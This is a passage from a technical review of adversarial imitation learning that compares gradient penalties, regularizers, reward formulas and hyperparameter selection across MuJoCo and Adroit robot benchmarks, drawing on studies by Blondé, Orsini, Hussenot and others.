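Blondé and colleagues used six MuJoCo tasks, ranging from an inverted double pendulum to Humanoid. Each agent normally received ten demonstrations, thinned in the usual way to about 500 state-action pairs, and all methods got the same demonstrations. The experts were PPO policies, typically trained for about 20 million steps.

Each run used 16 parallel workers, each with its own copy of the simulator, and averaged their gradients before every update. They repeated each experiment with five base seeds and count this as effectively 80 seeds. But the workers in a run share the same network weights, so each method has only five independent results. Runs lasted a fixed 12 or 48 hours, so slower methods got fewer updates.

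SAM earned almost no reward without the gradient penalty. Spectral normalization alone helped slightly, and combining it with label smoothing helped considerably, but performance stayed far below the expert's in both cases. With the gradient penalty, the agent came close to expert performance, and adding label smoothing made little further difference. The gap between agents with and without the penalty was small only on the pendulum, the easiest task.

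The weak result for spectral normalization suggests that limiting D's slope may not be sufficient. Normalizing every layer limits the logit's slope to at most 1, and converting the logit to a probability reduces slopes at least fourfold. D's slope is therefore at most 0.25, within the limit that the penalty is meant to enforce. Spectral normalization may have made the discriminator too weak to guide the policy, or the implementation may not have bounded the slope as tightly as it should in theory.

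Blondé and colleagues also replaced SAM's discriminator objective. One alternative treats the learner's samples as unlabelled rather than negative, so that the discriminator is not forced to reject good behaviour. On Hopper, this agent levelled off at a return of about 1,000, as Kostrikov and colleagues' agent did with a constant reward and no expert. Another, random expert distillation, fixes the reward before the policy starts learning. It trains a network to predict the outputs of a random network on expert data, and rewards the policy where the prediction error is low. On every task, this agent learned to stay upright but did not match the expert. Its reward soon became nearly the same for everything it did, which gave it little signal for improving. The comparison may understate the method's performance, because the original version used a hand-tuned reward scale for each task, while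 the study scaled the reward automatically.

On-policy GAIL reached peak performance without the gradient penalty, and on Ant and HalfCheetah it did so sooner than with it. On Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid the penalty made learning faster, and on Humanoid it also gave the best result. Blondé and colleagues take these results as some support for their view that bootstrapping is the bottleneck. But the off-policy version also trains its discriminator on old data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of bootstrapping from that of the old data.

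Their claim that the penalty is necessary and sufficient is empirical and limited to off-policy imitation in their own computational setting. This matters because a much larger study, covered in the next section, found that ordinary regularizers such as dropout can often work as well as the penalty. They reply that those regularizers limit the Lipschitz constant indirectly.

### Where to apply the penalty

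The penalty needs points at which to measure the slope, and Blondé and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them. The original method, WGAN-GP, picks a random point on the straight line between a random expert sample and a random learner sample. DRAGAN adds random noise to expert samples, because the discriminator tends to form peaks there. Their own variant, NAGARD, adds noise to the learner's samples instead. All three used k = 1 and λ = 10. In SAM, the learner's samples come from the replay buffer.

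| Variant | Points | Constraint score | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | none | near 0 | very poor |
| NAGARD | learner samples plus noise | 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the task | much better, but less stable |
| DRAGAN | expert samples plus noise | 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the task | much better, but unstable on Walker2d and HalfCheetah |
| WGAN-GP | between learner and expert samples | near 1 | best on all tasks but the pendulum |

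The constraint score measures how well D kept to the slope limit, as explained below.

Blondé and colleagues attribute WGAN-GP's advantage to smoothing D along lines between learner and expert samples. This produces a reward that rises gradually as the policy approaches the expert, so each improvement makes the next one easier to find. As the policy gets closer, the lines get shorter and the penalty concentrates on the remaining gap. DRAGAN and NAGARD keep spreading the penalty over the same large area, much of which the policy will never visit again.

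The size of that area may explain the result better than its location. Both methods add noise with a variance of 10 to each input, a value taken from image generation. On HalfCheetah, which has 23 inputs, this noise moves a sample by about 15 units on average, even though the benchmark clips each observation to between -5 and 5. Most of the penalized points are therefore far from both the expert's and the learner's samples, which also explains why the two variants behaved almost identically. A fair test of smoothing around the expert's samples would need much less noise.

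### Does a smooth discriminator predict a good policy?

Applying the penalty does not guarantee that D obeys it, so Blondé and colleagues measured the slope at the state-action pairs that the trained policy visited. They converted it to a score:

exp(-max(0, ‖∇D‖ - k)²)

The score is 1 wherever the slope is at most k. With k = 1, it falls to 0.37 at a slope of 2 and to 0.02 at a slope of 3.

Besides the variants in the table, they tested WGAN-GP with λ from 0.001 to 10, in factors of ten. The score rose with λ on every task. It was mostly near 0 at λ = 0.001 and at or close to 1 at λ = 1, and at λ = 10 the policy's actions always met the constraint. Across these settings, high scores went with high returns and low scores with low returns, so they conclude that each is a good predictor of the other.

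This score is a useful diagnostic because anyone can compute it without seeing the environment reward. But a good score is not enough. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere has a perfect score and gives the policy nothing to learn from. The experiment with k = 0 supports this, since a strong penalty towards zero slope keeps the slope of D well below 1 but produced a poor agent. The score can show that the discriminator is too steep, but a separate check is needed to show that its reward still distinguishes better from worse behaviour.

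### How steep can the critic become?

A smooth reward helps the critic only if the smoothness carries over to long-run totals. Suppose the reward changes by at most δ per unit of change in the state and action. Suppose also that the environment and the policy together can enlarge a small disturbance by at most a factor L per step. A disturbance of one unit now can then change the reward k steps later by at most δLᵏ, and the discount γ shrinks this by γᵏ. Adding up all future steps gives a limit on the slope of the true long-run value, which the critic tries to estimate:

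δ(1 + γL + (γL)² + ...) = δ / (1 - γL)

With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the critic can vary up to 100 times as fast as the reward. If L is 1.005, the factor is about 198. Once L reaches 1/0.99 (about 1.01), the sum diverges and there is no limit. Blondé and colleagues call this effect "compounding variations", by analogy with the compounding errors of behavioural cloning.

The paper's theorem gives a smaller upper limit, δ / √(1 - γ²C). The constant C corresponds to L² and equals A² max(1, B²), where A bounds how strongly the next state depends on the current state and action, and B bounds how strongly the policy's action depends on the state. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the limit is 7.1δ, which is too low. For example, suppose the state never changes, the policy always chooses the same action, and the reward is δ times the state. Then C is 1, and raising the state by one unit raises the total discounted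 reward by δ(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ...) = 100δ. The error comes from a step in the proof that replaces the square of a sum with the sum of the squares, which is not valid when the terms all point in the same direction. The same step affects C, which should be A²(1 + B²) in general. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because both formulas diverge at the same point for the same per-step factor.

Neither formula is very informative about the actual robots. Blondé and colleagues measure A as the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. For a robot with 11 state variables, such as Hopper, this gives 3.3 even if the state doesn't change, so the bound is infinite. A tighter measure of stretching would give 1 in that case, but a robot that is about to fall can easily amplify small disturbances by more than 1% per step.

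They also tried to reduce the effect of the dynamics directly. Their add-on, PURPLE, multiplies the reward by a factor between 0 and 1. In the version they tested on Hopper, the factor is smaller wherever a learned model of the environment changes steeply. The agent moved to less steep regions, but its return and learning speed stayed the same. They conclude that the values of C do not seem to affect the return in practice. The bound therefore explains how a steep reward could destabilize a critic, but it doesn't account for the difference the penalty made.

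Smoothing the critic alone was not enough either. SAM used TD3's target smoothing, which adds small random noise to the next action when computing the critic's target. Blondé and colleagues show that, for small noise, this approximates a gradient penalty on the critic, but only with respect to the action. Every agent in the main comparison used target smoothing, including those that had no discriminator penalty and learned nothing.

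### Smoothness as part of the method

GAIL is defined without a gradient penalty, but methods based on the Wasserstein distance need the Lipschitz limit from the start. This distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. It also equals the largest difference in average score between the two distributions that any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can produce. Without the limit, the discriminator could increase this difference indefinitely by scaling up its scores.

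*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses such a discriminator and still enforces the limit with the WGAN-GP penalty. It trains the policy off-policy with TD3 and uses the discriminator's score as the reward without taking a logarithm, so limiting the discriminator's slope also limits the reward's slope. GAIL's formula guarantees this only while D stays away from 1. The discriminator compares pairs of successive states in a representation learned beforehand from transitions that can come from a random policy. The penalty therefore limits how fast the reward changes with that representation, but a small change in the robot's joints can still change the reward sharply if the representation amplifies it.

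*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) also requires the reward to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its reward compares the outputs of two networks, a predictor and a prior. A theorem in the paper derives the reward's Lipschitz constant from those of the two networks and the comparison function, so the reward's smoothness can be controlled through these parts, much as spectral normalization controls a network's smoothness through its layers.

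## Testing fifty design choices at once: the study of 500,000 agents

Blondé and colleagues tested the gradient penalty with most other settings of their algorithm fixed, so their result may depend on those settings, such as the discriminator's learning rate. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, varied more than fifty settings together and trained over 500,000 agents. They found that other regularizers (restraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely) often work as well as the gradient penalty, and that four of the standard robot tasks need no regularizer.

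### How the study worked

The researchers wrote one program whose settings can be changed to reproduce most earlier adversarial imitation methods, including DAC. For each configuration, they picked a value for every setting at random from a short list. The discriminator's learning rate, for example, had six possible values between 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁴.

The study used ten tasks. Five use the usual MuJoCo robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The other five come from Adroit, where a simulated five-fingered hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. A trained agent supplied demonstrations for all three hand tasks, and a human operator supplied a second set for the door and the hammer, which count as separate tasks. Each task came with 11 demonstrations, keeping only every 20th step. None of the tasks uses camera images, so the findings may not carry over to discriminators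 that work on pixels.

Orsini and colleagues first ran a wide sweep of 57 settings to discard clearly bad options. They tested 12,083 random configurations on each task, for a total of over 120,000 agents. The main sweep then varied the 43 remaining settings in 25,334 configurations per task, for a total of over 250,000 agents. Smaller sweeps covered computing speed and follow-up questions.

The table shows how much the pruning helped. Nine out of ten random configurations finished training below the normalized score given.

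| Task | Wide sweep | Main sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Walker2d | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Ant | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Humanoid | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Pen | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Hammer | 0.16 | 1.08 |
| Door | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Hammer, human data | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Door, human data | 0.07 | 0.25 |

On Ant, nine out of ten configurations in the wide sweep ended below 0.18, although the experimenters had chosen every range by hand to include good values. Configurations did much better on Hopper. The improvement in the main sweep is partly circular, because the experimenters pruned the ranges using results from the same ten tasks and the environment reward. The pruned ranges might help less on a new task.

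To compare options, Orsini and colleagues tested each agent ten times during training, for 50 episodes each time, and averaged the results. This score favours agents that learn quickly. For each option, such as dropout, they reported the 95th percentile, the score that only 5% of the agents using that option exceeded. The chance that 13 random configurations with that option all score below this level is 0.95¹³, or about 51%, so the reported figure is roughly what a user could expect from the best of 13 random attempts.

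Random sampling avoids the common mistake of testing a change to one design choice while leaving the other settings at values tuned for the original. In Orsini and colleagues' data, for example, a discriminator without a regularizer worked best at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. A team that tuned its discriminator with a gradient penalty might settle on 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead. If it then removed the penalty, kept that learning rate and saw the agent fail, it would conclude that the penalty was essential, even though a lower learning rate might have prevented the failure.

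The percentile is itself biased towards options that work with many different settings. Only about one in six agents without a regularizer used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. If only those agents did well, the top 5% of all agents without a regularizer would be the top 30% of those with the right learning rate, and the score would understate what careful tuning could achieve. Orsini and colleagues recognised this problem and also compared the regularizers at their best settings.

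### What mattered for the learner

Observation normalization, which rescales each state variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, stood out among the choices. It often changed performance much more than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm did. The means and standard deviations came either from the demonstrations, which kept them fixed, or from everything the learner had seen so far. Normalization could help a lot or do serious harm depending on the task, and neither version was consistently better.

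Part of the explanation may be that normalization changes the effect of limiting the discriminator's slope. Suppose good and bad behaviour differ by 0.1 in one joint angle, and the logit has a maximum slope of 1. The logit can then differ by at most 0.1 between the two, so D can rise only from 0.5 to 0.52, which barely separates them. If that angle has a standard deviation of 0.1, normalization stretches the difference to 1, and D can rise to 0.73. Consistent with this, Orsini and colleagues found that the effect of a regularizer on Ant depended strongly on normalization.

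Fixed normalization is also risky when a variable hardly changes in the demonstrations. The program divides by the standard deviation or 0.001, whichever is larger, so it can magnify the learner's changes in that variable up to a thousandfold. The discriminator could then use that variable alone to distinguish the learner from the expert.

Among the reward formulas, AIRL's logit did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained agent, provided the program used DAC's absorbing states. The ln D formula was slightly worse, and FAIRL's did so badly in the wide sweep that it was left out of the main one. Without absorbing states, GAIL's formula was far ahead on the five tasks where a fall or a dropped pen ends the episode early, but this lead disappeared when they were added. Orsini and colleagues conclude that without absorbing states, much of the learning came from the always-positive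 reward rather than imitation.

Blondé and colleagues also used absorbing states, yet GAIL's formula did far better than the logit in their experiments. The two studies apply the gradient penalty to different quantities, which may partly explain the disagreement. Blondé and colleagues limit the slope of D, but the logit can still be a thousand times steeper than D when D is near 0. Orsini and colleagues limit the slope of the logit. GAIL's reward changes D times as fast as the logit, and ln D changes 1 - D times as fast. Neither factor exceeds 1, so a smooth logit makes all three rewards smooth.

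The sweep also helps explain why DAC needed so much less simulation than GAIL, from which it differed in several ways at once. PPO used significantly more simulator steps than the three off-policy algorithms (SAC, TD3 and D4PG, a relative of TD3), which performed about equally well. The discriminator trained on replayed data in every run, including those with PPO, so the difference in steps comes from how the policy learns.

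The discount, which sets how much future reward counts, was one of the most important settings. The sweep also tried 0.9 and 0.997, but values of 0.97 to 0.99 worked on all tasks. Errors in the learned reward accumulate more when the discount is high. A constant error of 0.1 adds up to 3.3 with a discount of 0.97 and to 33 with 0.997. Larger critic networks also helped significantly, but the size of the policy network made little difference.

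Pretraining the policy with behavioural cloning helped very little in most environments, because the untrained critic and discriminator soon made the cloned policy worse. Adding expert transitions to the learner's batches helped just as little. On Humanoid, even one expert transition for every 256 of the learner's own significantly hurt performance. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the discriminator overfits the demonstrations and gives these transitions rewards that are too high.

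### A small discriminator that learns slowly

A discriminator with one hidden layer gave the best results on every task. The study's best configuration has 64 units in that layer, compared with two layers of 256 for the policy and the critic. Giving the discriminator actions as well as states helped, but states alone worked almost as well.

AIRL's discriminator did not improve imitation. The h terms hardly affected performance, and including the policy's action probability significantly hurt it, mainly with SAC. This harm is consistent with the mismatch with replayed data in Arnob's method. Neither result counts against using AIRL for its original purpose, learning a transferable reward.

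The discriminator worked best with the largest replay buffer in the sweep, which held three million transitions. This supports DAC's practice of keeping old data. But the smallest buffer held 300,000 transitions, or 300 full episodes on the MuJoCo robots, so the study can't show whether a short buffer of recent data would do better.

Orsini and colleagues compared seven regularizers. Besides the gradient penalty and spectral normalization, which limit the discriminator's slope, they tried these five:

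- Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so the discriminator cannot rely on a few inputs or units. The best version switched off half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units at a time.
- Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every update, so only weights that the data keep reinforcing stay large. The best strength was 10, far above the usual values in supervised learning. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, this would halve an unused weight in about 2,300 updates.
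- Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of expert and learner samples. A blend that is 70% expert gets the label 0.7, so D learns to rise gradually between the two kinds of data.
- The entropy bonus lowers the loss when D is close to 0.5, which discourages the discriminator from being very certain.
- The positive-unlabelled loss, which Blondé and colleagues also tried, assumes that a share η of the learner's behaviour is already as good as the expert's. The ideal D is then ηρ_E/ρ_π wherever this is below 1. With the best value, η = 0.7, a pair that both visit equally often gets D = 0.7 instead of 0.5.

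Spectral normalization performed best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay performed equally well and were only slightly behind. The ranking stayed the same when each regularizer had its own best settings. These results surprised Orsini and colleagues, who had not seen dropout or weight decay in earlier adversarial imitation papers.

They then combined the best value of every setting into one configuration and trained it with 30 random seeds per regularizer. The learning rate and normalization could still vary between regularizers and tasks. Regularizers made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, where agents without one achieved excellent results. They helped more on Humanoid and the hand tasks, where several regularizers usually worked about equally well.

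The discriminator's learning rate explains much of the results without a regularizer. The best rate was then 10⁻⁶, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy and critic. The entropy bonus and the positive-unlabelled loss needed the same low rate, while the other regularizers were much less sensitive to the learning rate. Orsini and colleagues suspect that very slow learning acts as a regularizer. Adam, the optimizer they used, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one update. At 10⁻⁶, 100,000 updates can therefore move a weight by about 0.1 at most, which makes it hard for the discriminator to form steep peaks around the expert's data.

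### Is the gradient penalty necessary?

These results contradict the general claim that off-policy imitation needs a gradient penalty. On four of the robots where Blondé and colleagues' agents had failed without the penalty, Orsini and colleagues got excellent results with no explicit regularizer. Their results were closer on Humanoid, where regularization helped in both studies.

In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that the successful alternatives also make the discriminator smoother. They cite a result that dropout multiplies a layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 - r, where r is the share of units it switches off. With the best dropout rates above, the two layers would give a combined factor of 0.5 × 0.25, or one eighth. The network could offset this with larger weights, so dropout does not guarantee any particular limit on the constant. Blondé and colleagues also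 argue that weight decay in the last layer limits how much the output can change, and that mixup trains the network to respond predictably to blended inputs.

The learning-rate results support this reply to some extent. The entropy bonus and the positive-unlabelled loss change the discriminator's target outputs without directly limiting its slope, and both needed very slow training. But the reply does not explain the results for agents that had no regularizer. Slow training may have kept their discriminators smooth too, and measuring the slopes would test this. The evidence so far is consistent with smoothness being necessary, but not with the gradient penalty being necessary.

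The studies' results also differ on spectral normalization, which was the best regularizer in the sweep but left Blondé and colleagues' agents far below the expert. Blondé and colleagues normalized the observations for the policy and critic but not for the discriminator, because normalizing the discriminator's observations mostly hurt performance in their tests with the gradient penalty. In the joint-angle example above, limiting D's slope without normalizing the observations leaves D almost flat. That could explain why their spectrally normalized discriminator gave so little guidance, although neither team tested this directly.

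Differences in how much tuning was possible explain much of the dispute. Blondé and colleagues used essentially one configuration and a fixed running time, and under those conditions the method succeeded only with the penalty. Orsini and colleagues could search thousands of configurations and find the unusual learning rate at which a plain discriminator works. Someone who can do only a few training runs is better off with spectral normalization, dropout, weight decay or a gradient penalty, because these depend less on finding the right learning rate.

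### Human demonstrations change the ranking

Most research on adversarial imitation uses demonstrations from a trained agent. Orsini and colleagues compared these with human demonstrations on the door and hammer tasks, and several of the rankings changed:

| Choice | Trained agent's data | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | AIRL: logit | GAIL: -ln(1 - D) |
| Best discriminator input | usually states and actions | states without actions |
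| Size of the discriminator's hidden layer | of little importance unless very small | smaller is significantly better |
| Need for a regularizer | depends on the task's difficulty | greater |

A lower discriminator learning rate also worked better with human data. With the best configuration, the positive-unlabelled loss overtook spectral normalization on both human data sets. Human data needed more regularization, which Orsini and colleagues take as a sign that a discriminator can more easily overfit a person's individual habits.

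People behave differently from trained policies. A human operator may pause to think, so the most likely action in that state is to do nothing and the useful action is rare. The operators could also end a demonstration when they considered the task done, whereas the learner must always continue for 200 steps. The learner may therefore be unable to match the human's distribution of states exactly.

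This may be why GAIL's formula did better. Suppose the door is open and the human's recording has stopped, but the learner must keep moving for another 50 steps. The discriminator assigns D = 0.001 to these extra states because only the learner visits them. The AIRL reward is then -6.91 per step, or about -345 in total, while the GAIL reward is close to zero. AIRL's formula could push the policy to open the door later to avoid this penalty. Orsini and colleagues explain the difference through the divergences, since the penalty for visiting a state that the expert never visits is unlimited under reverse KL but limited under Jensen-Shannon. The fixed length may also explain why actions did not help, since the learner may have to repeat the human's movement at another speed, which requires different actions in similar states.

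A high score on these tasks does not always mean close imitation. The human hammer demonstrations averaged 3,071 points of environment reward, and some probably failed. The best agent in the main sweep scored 5.55 on the normalized scale, or about 18,300 points, far more than the human it was supposed to imitate and well above even the trained expert's 12,794. Environment reward is a reasonable measure of usefulness, as Orsini and colleagues argue, but not of how well a policy reproduces human behaviour.

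The study used only two human data sets, both for the same simulated hand, so it cannot establish which settings suit human data in general. It does show that a ranking of settings based on a trained agent's demonstrations can be wrong for human demonstrations.

### Training in less time

Another sweep tested 7,991 configurations per task to measure how much computation training takes. It varied the batch size (the number of transitions in each update) and the replay ratio (how many times the program uses each transition on average).

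For most batch sizes, the best replay ratio was equal to the batch size. With batches of 256, this means each transition is used in 256 updates on average, or one update per simulator step. DAC uses the same ratio but runs its updates at the end of each episode. At one update per step, the batch size hardly mattered. Training the discriminator on twice as many batches as the policy helped slightly on the hand tasks.

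Graphics processors and similar chips are inefficient when they receive many small jobs one at a time. Orsini and colleagues therefore let the simulator run for several steps, then sent the chip several batches together to process one after another. The number of updates stays the same, but the policy acts for several steps without learning. Sending eight batches at a time cut training time by a factor of two to three, with almost no loss in learning per simulator step. Sending 16 or more had a small negative effect.

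### How much depends on the implementation

Reinforcement learning researchers already had reason to distrust comparisons between algorithms. Peter Henderson and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) that results can change considerably with the random seed, the scale of the reward and the code base, and that the same setting can affect two algorithms differently. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which they ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Fu and colleagues and Blondé and colleagues also based each of their results on five runs. The main sweep, by contrast, had about 3,200 agents per regularizer on each task.

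Orsini and colleagues took their method from *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a study of more than 250,000 experiments with ordinary rewards. That study found, surprisingly, that the distribution of actions before training has a large effect on performance. It also describes a result by Logan Engstrom and colleagues, who compared PPO with TRPO and attributed most of PPO's advantage to details of its code. GAIL originally used TRPO, and many later versions use PPO, so a newer imitation method can perform better because of this change alone.

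Studies of image generators also suggest that the gradient penalty can help regardless of the theory behind it. Blondé and colleagues cite a large comparison by Mario Lucic and colleagues, in which the penalty, designed for the Wasserstein loss, improved generators that used the original GAN loss. A follow-up study found that the Wasserstein loss did not consistently beat the original across settings.

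A weak baseline can also make a new imitation method look better than it is. To address this, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) released *imitation*, a software library with tested versions of seven algorithms. Its versions of GAIL and AIRL share most of their code and differ only in the discriminator. The benchmark tasks have a fixed length, so the episode continues even if a robot falls over. This removes early endings altogether, unlike DAC's absorbing states.

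Converted to the normalized scale, the averages over five seeds are:

| Task | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Swimmer | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Ant | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Fu and colleagues had found a negligible difference between GAIL and AIRL, including on an ant task. Gleave and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used a customised ant and did not include the walker, so AIRL may do badly on the standard versions. When carefully implemented, cloning comes close to GAIL on most tasks in the table and beats it on HalfCheetah.

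Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, gave each algorithm the same tuning budget and judged adversarial methods less favourably. They used four robots in a different simulator, PyBullet, with PPO as the learner. No adversarial method was consistently better than the others, and cloning was competitive on the tasks with fewer state variables. GMMIL, which replaces the discriminator with a fixed measure of similarity to the expert's samples, performed best overall. They recommend trying non-adversarial methods first.

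Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's set-up probably explains much of GAIL's poor performance. On Hopper, GAIL scored about 13 in all five runs, while the demonstrations averaged 1,078. They replaced GAIL's reward with the logit and left out absorbing states, which gives a poor policy an incentive to end the episode by falling. The learner was also weak. On Walker2D, PPO trained on the true reward reached only 536, less than half the demonstrations' average of 1,107. The recommendation may still be sensible for someone with a small tuning budget, but the experiment does not show how well a well-configured adversarial method can perform.

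More recent comparisons are narrower, and most accompany new methods. In 2025, Chirra and colleagues tested the reward formulas and ranked GAIL and AIRL in the same order as the sweep on robots, but not on arcade games. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) addresses another obstacle to comparing results. Several popular collections of demonstrations use version 2 of the MuJoCo tasks, as Orsini and colleagues did. This paper uses a collection for version 4 that also includes the experts' weights, so other researchers can rerun the experts and the experiments with the same seeds.

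The sweep's finding that cloning first helps little is also limited to the options it tested, none of which gave the discriminator a useful starting point as well. The co-pretraining method of Xu and colleagues provides one, but they tested it on eight simulated control tasks, again with demonstrations from a trained agent, so it remains unclear whether its advantage would carry over to human data.

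## Choosing hyperparameters when no reward can be observed

Orsini and colleagues found the unusual learning rate at which an unregularized discriminator works by scoring every agent with the environment reward. People who need imitation learning usually have no such reward, and if they had one, they could train a policy on it directly. Yet most published results use hyperparameters that the experimenters chose by looking at the environment reward. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) measured how much performance depends on choosing hyperparameters this way and tested several substitutes for the reward that users could compute in practice.

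### How tuning inflates a score

Suppose a team tries 25 settings that are all equally good. On the normalized scale, a training run scores 0.70 on average with any of them, but luck with the random seed spreads individual runs around that average with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the team runs every setting once and reports the best result, it will report about 0.90, because the largest of 25 normally distributed numbers lies on average about two standard deviations above the mean. Other budgets give these averages for the best result:

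| Settings tried | One seed each | Mean of five seeds each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

With one seed per setting, a new method tuned over 100 settings would appear to score 0.13 higher than an identical baseline tuned over five. The winning policy may have a true score of 0.95, but a team can pick it out and keep it only if they can see the reward. Otherwise, they cannot tell the lucky run from the others and should expect 0.70.

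*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures this bias in ordinary reinforcement learning. With ten or fewer seeds, which is common in published work, picking the best setting separately for each environment overstated performance several times as much as picking one setting for all of them. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds and reporting only those runs removes the inflation. But the first round may have picked an inferior setting that got lucky, so according to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the new runs are likely to understate the best performance the algorithm can reach.

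Reporting the best evaluation within a training run has a similar effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) gives the example of CURL, an algorithm for Atari games, whose reported scores were the highest of ten evaluations during training and so overstated its performance. The same practice occurs in imitation learning. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each configuration ten times during training, scored it by its highest average environment reward, and searched for the configuration with the highest score.

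### An experiment with simulated users

Hussenot and colleagues used behavioural cloning, an adversarial method and PWIL (primal Wasserstein imitation learning). The adversarial method was much like DAC, with SAC as the learner and a reward formula drawn at random from GAIL's, AIRL's and ln D. PWIL has no discriminator and computes its reward from distances to the expert's data.

The nine tasks were five standard MuJoCo robot tasks and four Adroit hand tasks: pen, door, hammer, and "relocate", in which the hand carries an object to a target. Each robot task had 11 demonstrations for training and each hand task had 20, plus five held out for validation. Hussenot and colleagues kept every time step because they saw little practical reason to thin the data.

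For every algorithm on every task, they trained 500 agents, 100 random configurations for each of five seeds. They then imitated a user with a modest budget. From the 100 configurations of one seed, they drew 25 at random, picked the policy that looked best according to a proxy, and only then looked up its environment reward. They repeated this 20 times per seed, which amounts to 100 simulated users. The proxies were:

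- **Action error.** The program shows the policy the expert's recorded states and averages the squared difference between its actions and the expert's, with every action coordinate rescaled to run from -1 to 1. This does not require running the policy in the environment. One version uses the training demonstrations and another the held-out ones.
- **State distance.** The program runs the policy for ten episodes and computes the Wasserstein distance between the states it visits and the expert's, after rescaling each state variable to a standard deviation of 1. If the expert's states are 0, 1 and 2 and the policy's are 0, 1 and 5, the cheapest way to match them moves one state by 3, so the average distance is 1. Hussenot and colleagues used a faster approximation, again with a training and a held-out version.
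- **Unfamiliarity.** This is the prediction error that random expert distillation uses as a reward, measured on the states the policy visits. A low error suggests that the policy stays where the expert went, but a policy that stands still in one familiar state can also score well.
- **Imitation return.** This is the sum of the learned rewards over an episode. Behavioural cloning has no learned reward, so the proxy does not apply to it.

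### How much each proxy loses

When the simulated users could see the environment reward and could also stop training early, all three algorithms matched or beat the expert on almost every task. Cloning scored well above the expert on the pen task, which Hussenot and colleagues consider an artifact of selection, since an imitator has no reason to surpass its model. Selection by proxy gave these results:

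| Proxy | Robots | Hand tasks |
|---|---|---|
| State distance | best proxy for every algorithm | best proxy, but well below selection by reward |
| Action error | worse than state distance | worse than state distance |
| Unfamiliarity | good, but behind state distance | weaker than on the robots |
| Imitation return | usually worse than action error; about equal for PWIL | usually worse than action error |

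The gap on the hand tasks was large for all three algorithms, so published scores on these tasks can greatly overstate what a user without the reward would get. The gap probably arises partly because the state distance weights every variable equally. A hand that moves correctly but never grips the object can still look close to the expert if only a few variables describe the object.

Results were better when the simulated users also used the proxy to choose among the three algorithms. Selecting by state distance then gave returns similar to the demonstrator's on both groups of tasks, about as good as using the best algorithm throughout. Selecting by action error performed roughly as well as cloning, even where cloning was not the best algorithm. Cloning minimizes exactly this error, and Hussenot and colleagues found that the policies with the lowest action error were cloned ones that performed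 clearly worse than others.

Proxies computed on training demonstrations worked about as well as those computed on held-out ones, which suggests using all the demonstrations for training. State distance was also useful for early stopping. Using it to choose among the 20 snapshots saved during each run almost always improved the result, unless the task was already nearly solved, and it helped PWIL most on the hand tasks.

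These comparisons do not isolate the type of demonstration, because the task changed whenever the data source did. A SAC agent produced the robot data, while the hand data came from the "expert" sets of a public collection. The comparisons also leave out human demonstrations, for which Orsini and colleagues found different best settings. When a human recording ends before the learner's episode, the state distance would penalize the extra time, as AIRL's reward does.

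### Borrowing settings from another task

A user could instead tune on a similar task whose reward is known. Hussenot and colleagues printed the normalized score for every pair of tasks, using state distance for early stopping. Averaging those scores gives:

| Settings chosen on | Used on | Cloning | Adversarial | PWIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same robot | that robot | 0.78 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| another robot | a robot | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
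| a hand task | a robot | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| the same hand task | that hand task | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| another hand task | a hand task | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| a robot | a hand task | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Across all nine tasks, the adversarial method's score drops from 1.05 with settings chosen on the same task to 0.56 with settings chosen on another task. Cloning drops only from 0.89 to 0.64. Some of the drop comes from the luck described above, because a lucky run raises the same-task score but does not help on another task.

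The source task matters a great deal for the adversarial method. Settings chosen on Hopper averaged 0.24 on the other eight tasks, while settings chosen on relocate averaged 0.78. Hopper is a popular test task, so this is a warning against tuning on it and assuming that the settings will carry over. For cloning, settings from the robots worked well on the hand tasks but not the reverse. (The paper's text gives the opposite direction, which its printed scores contradict.)

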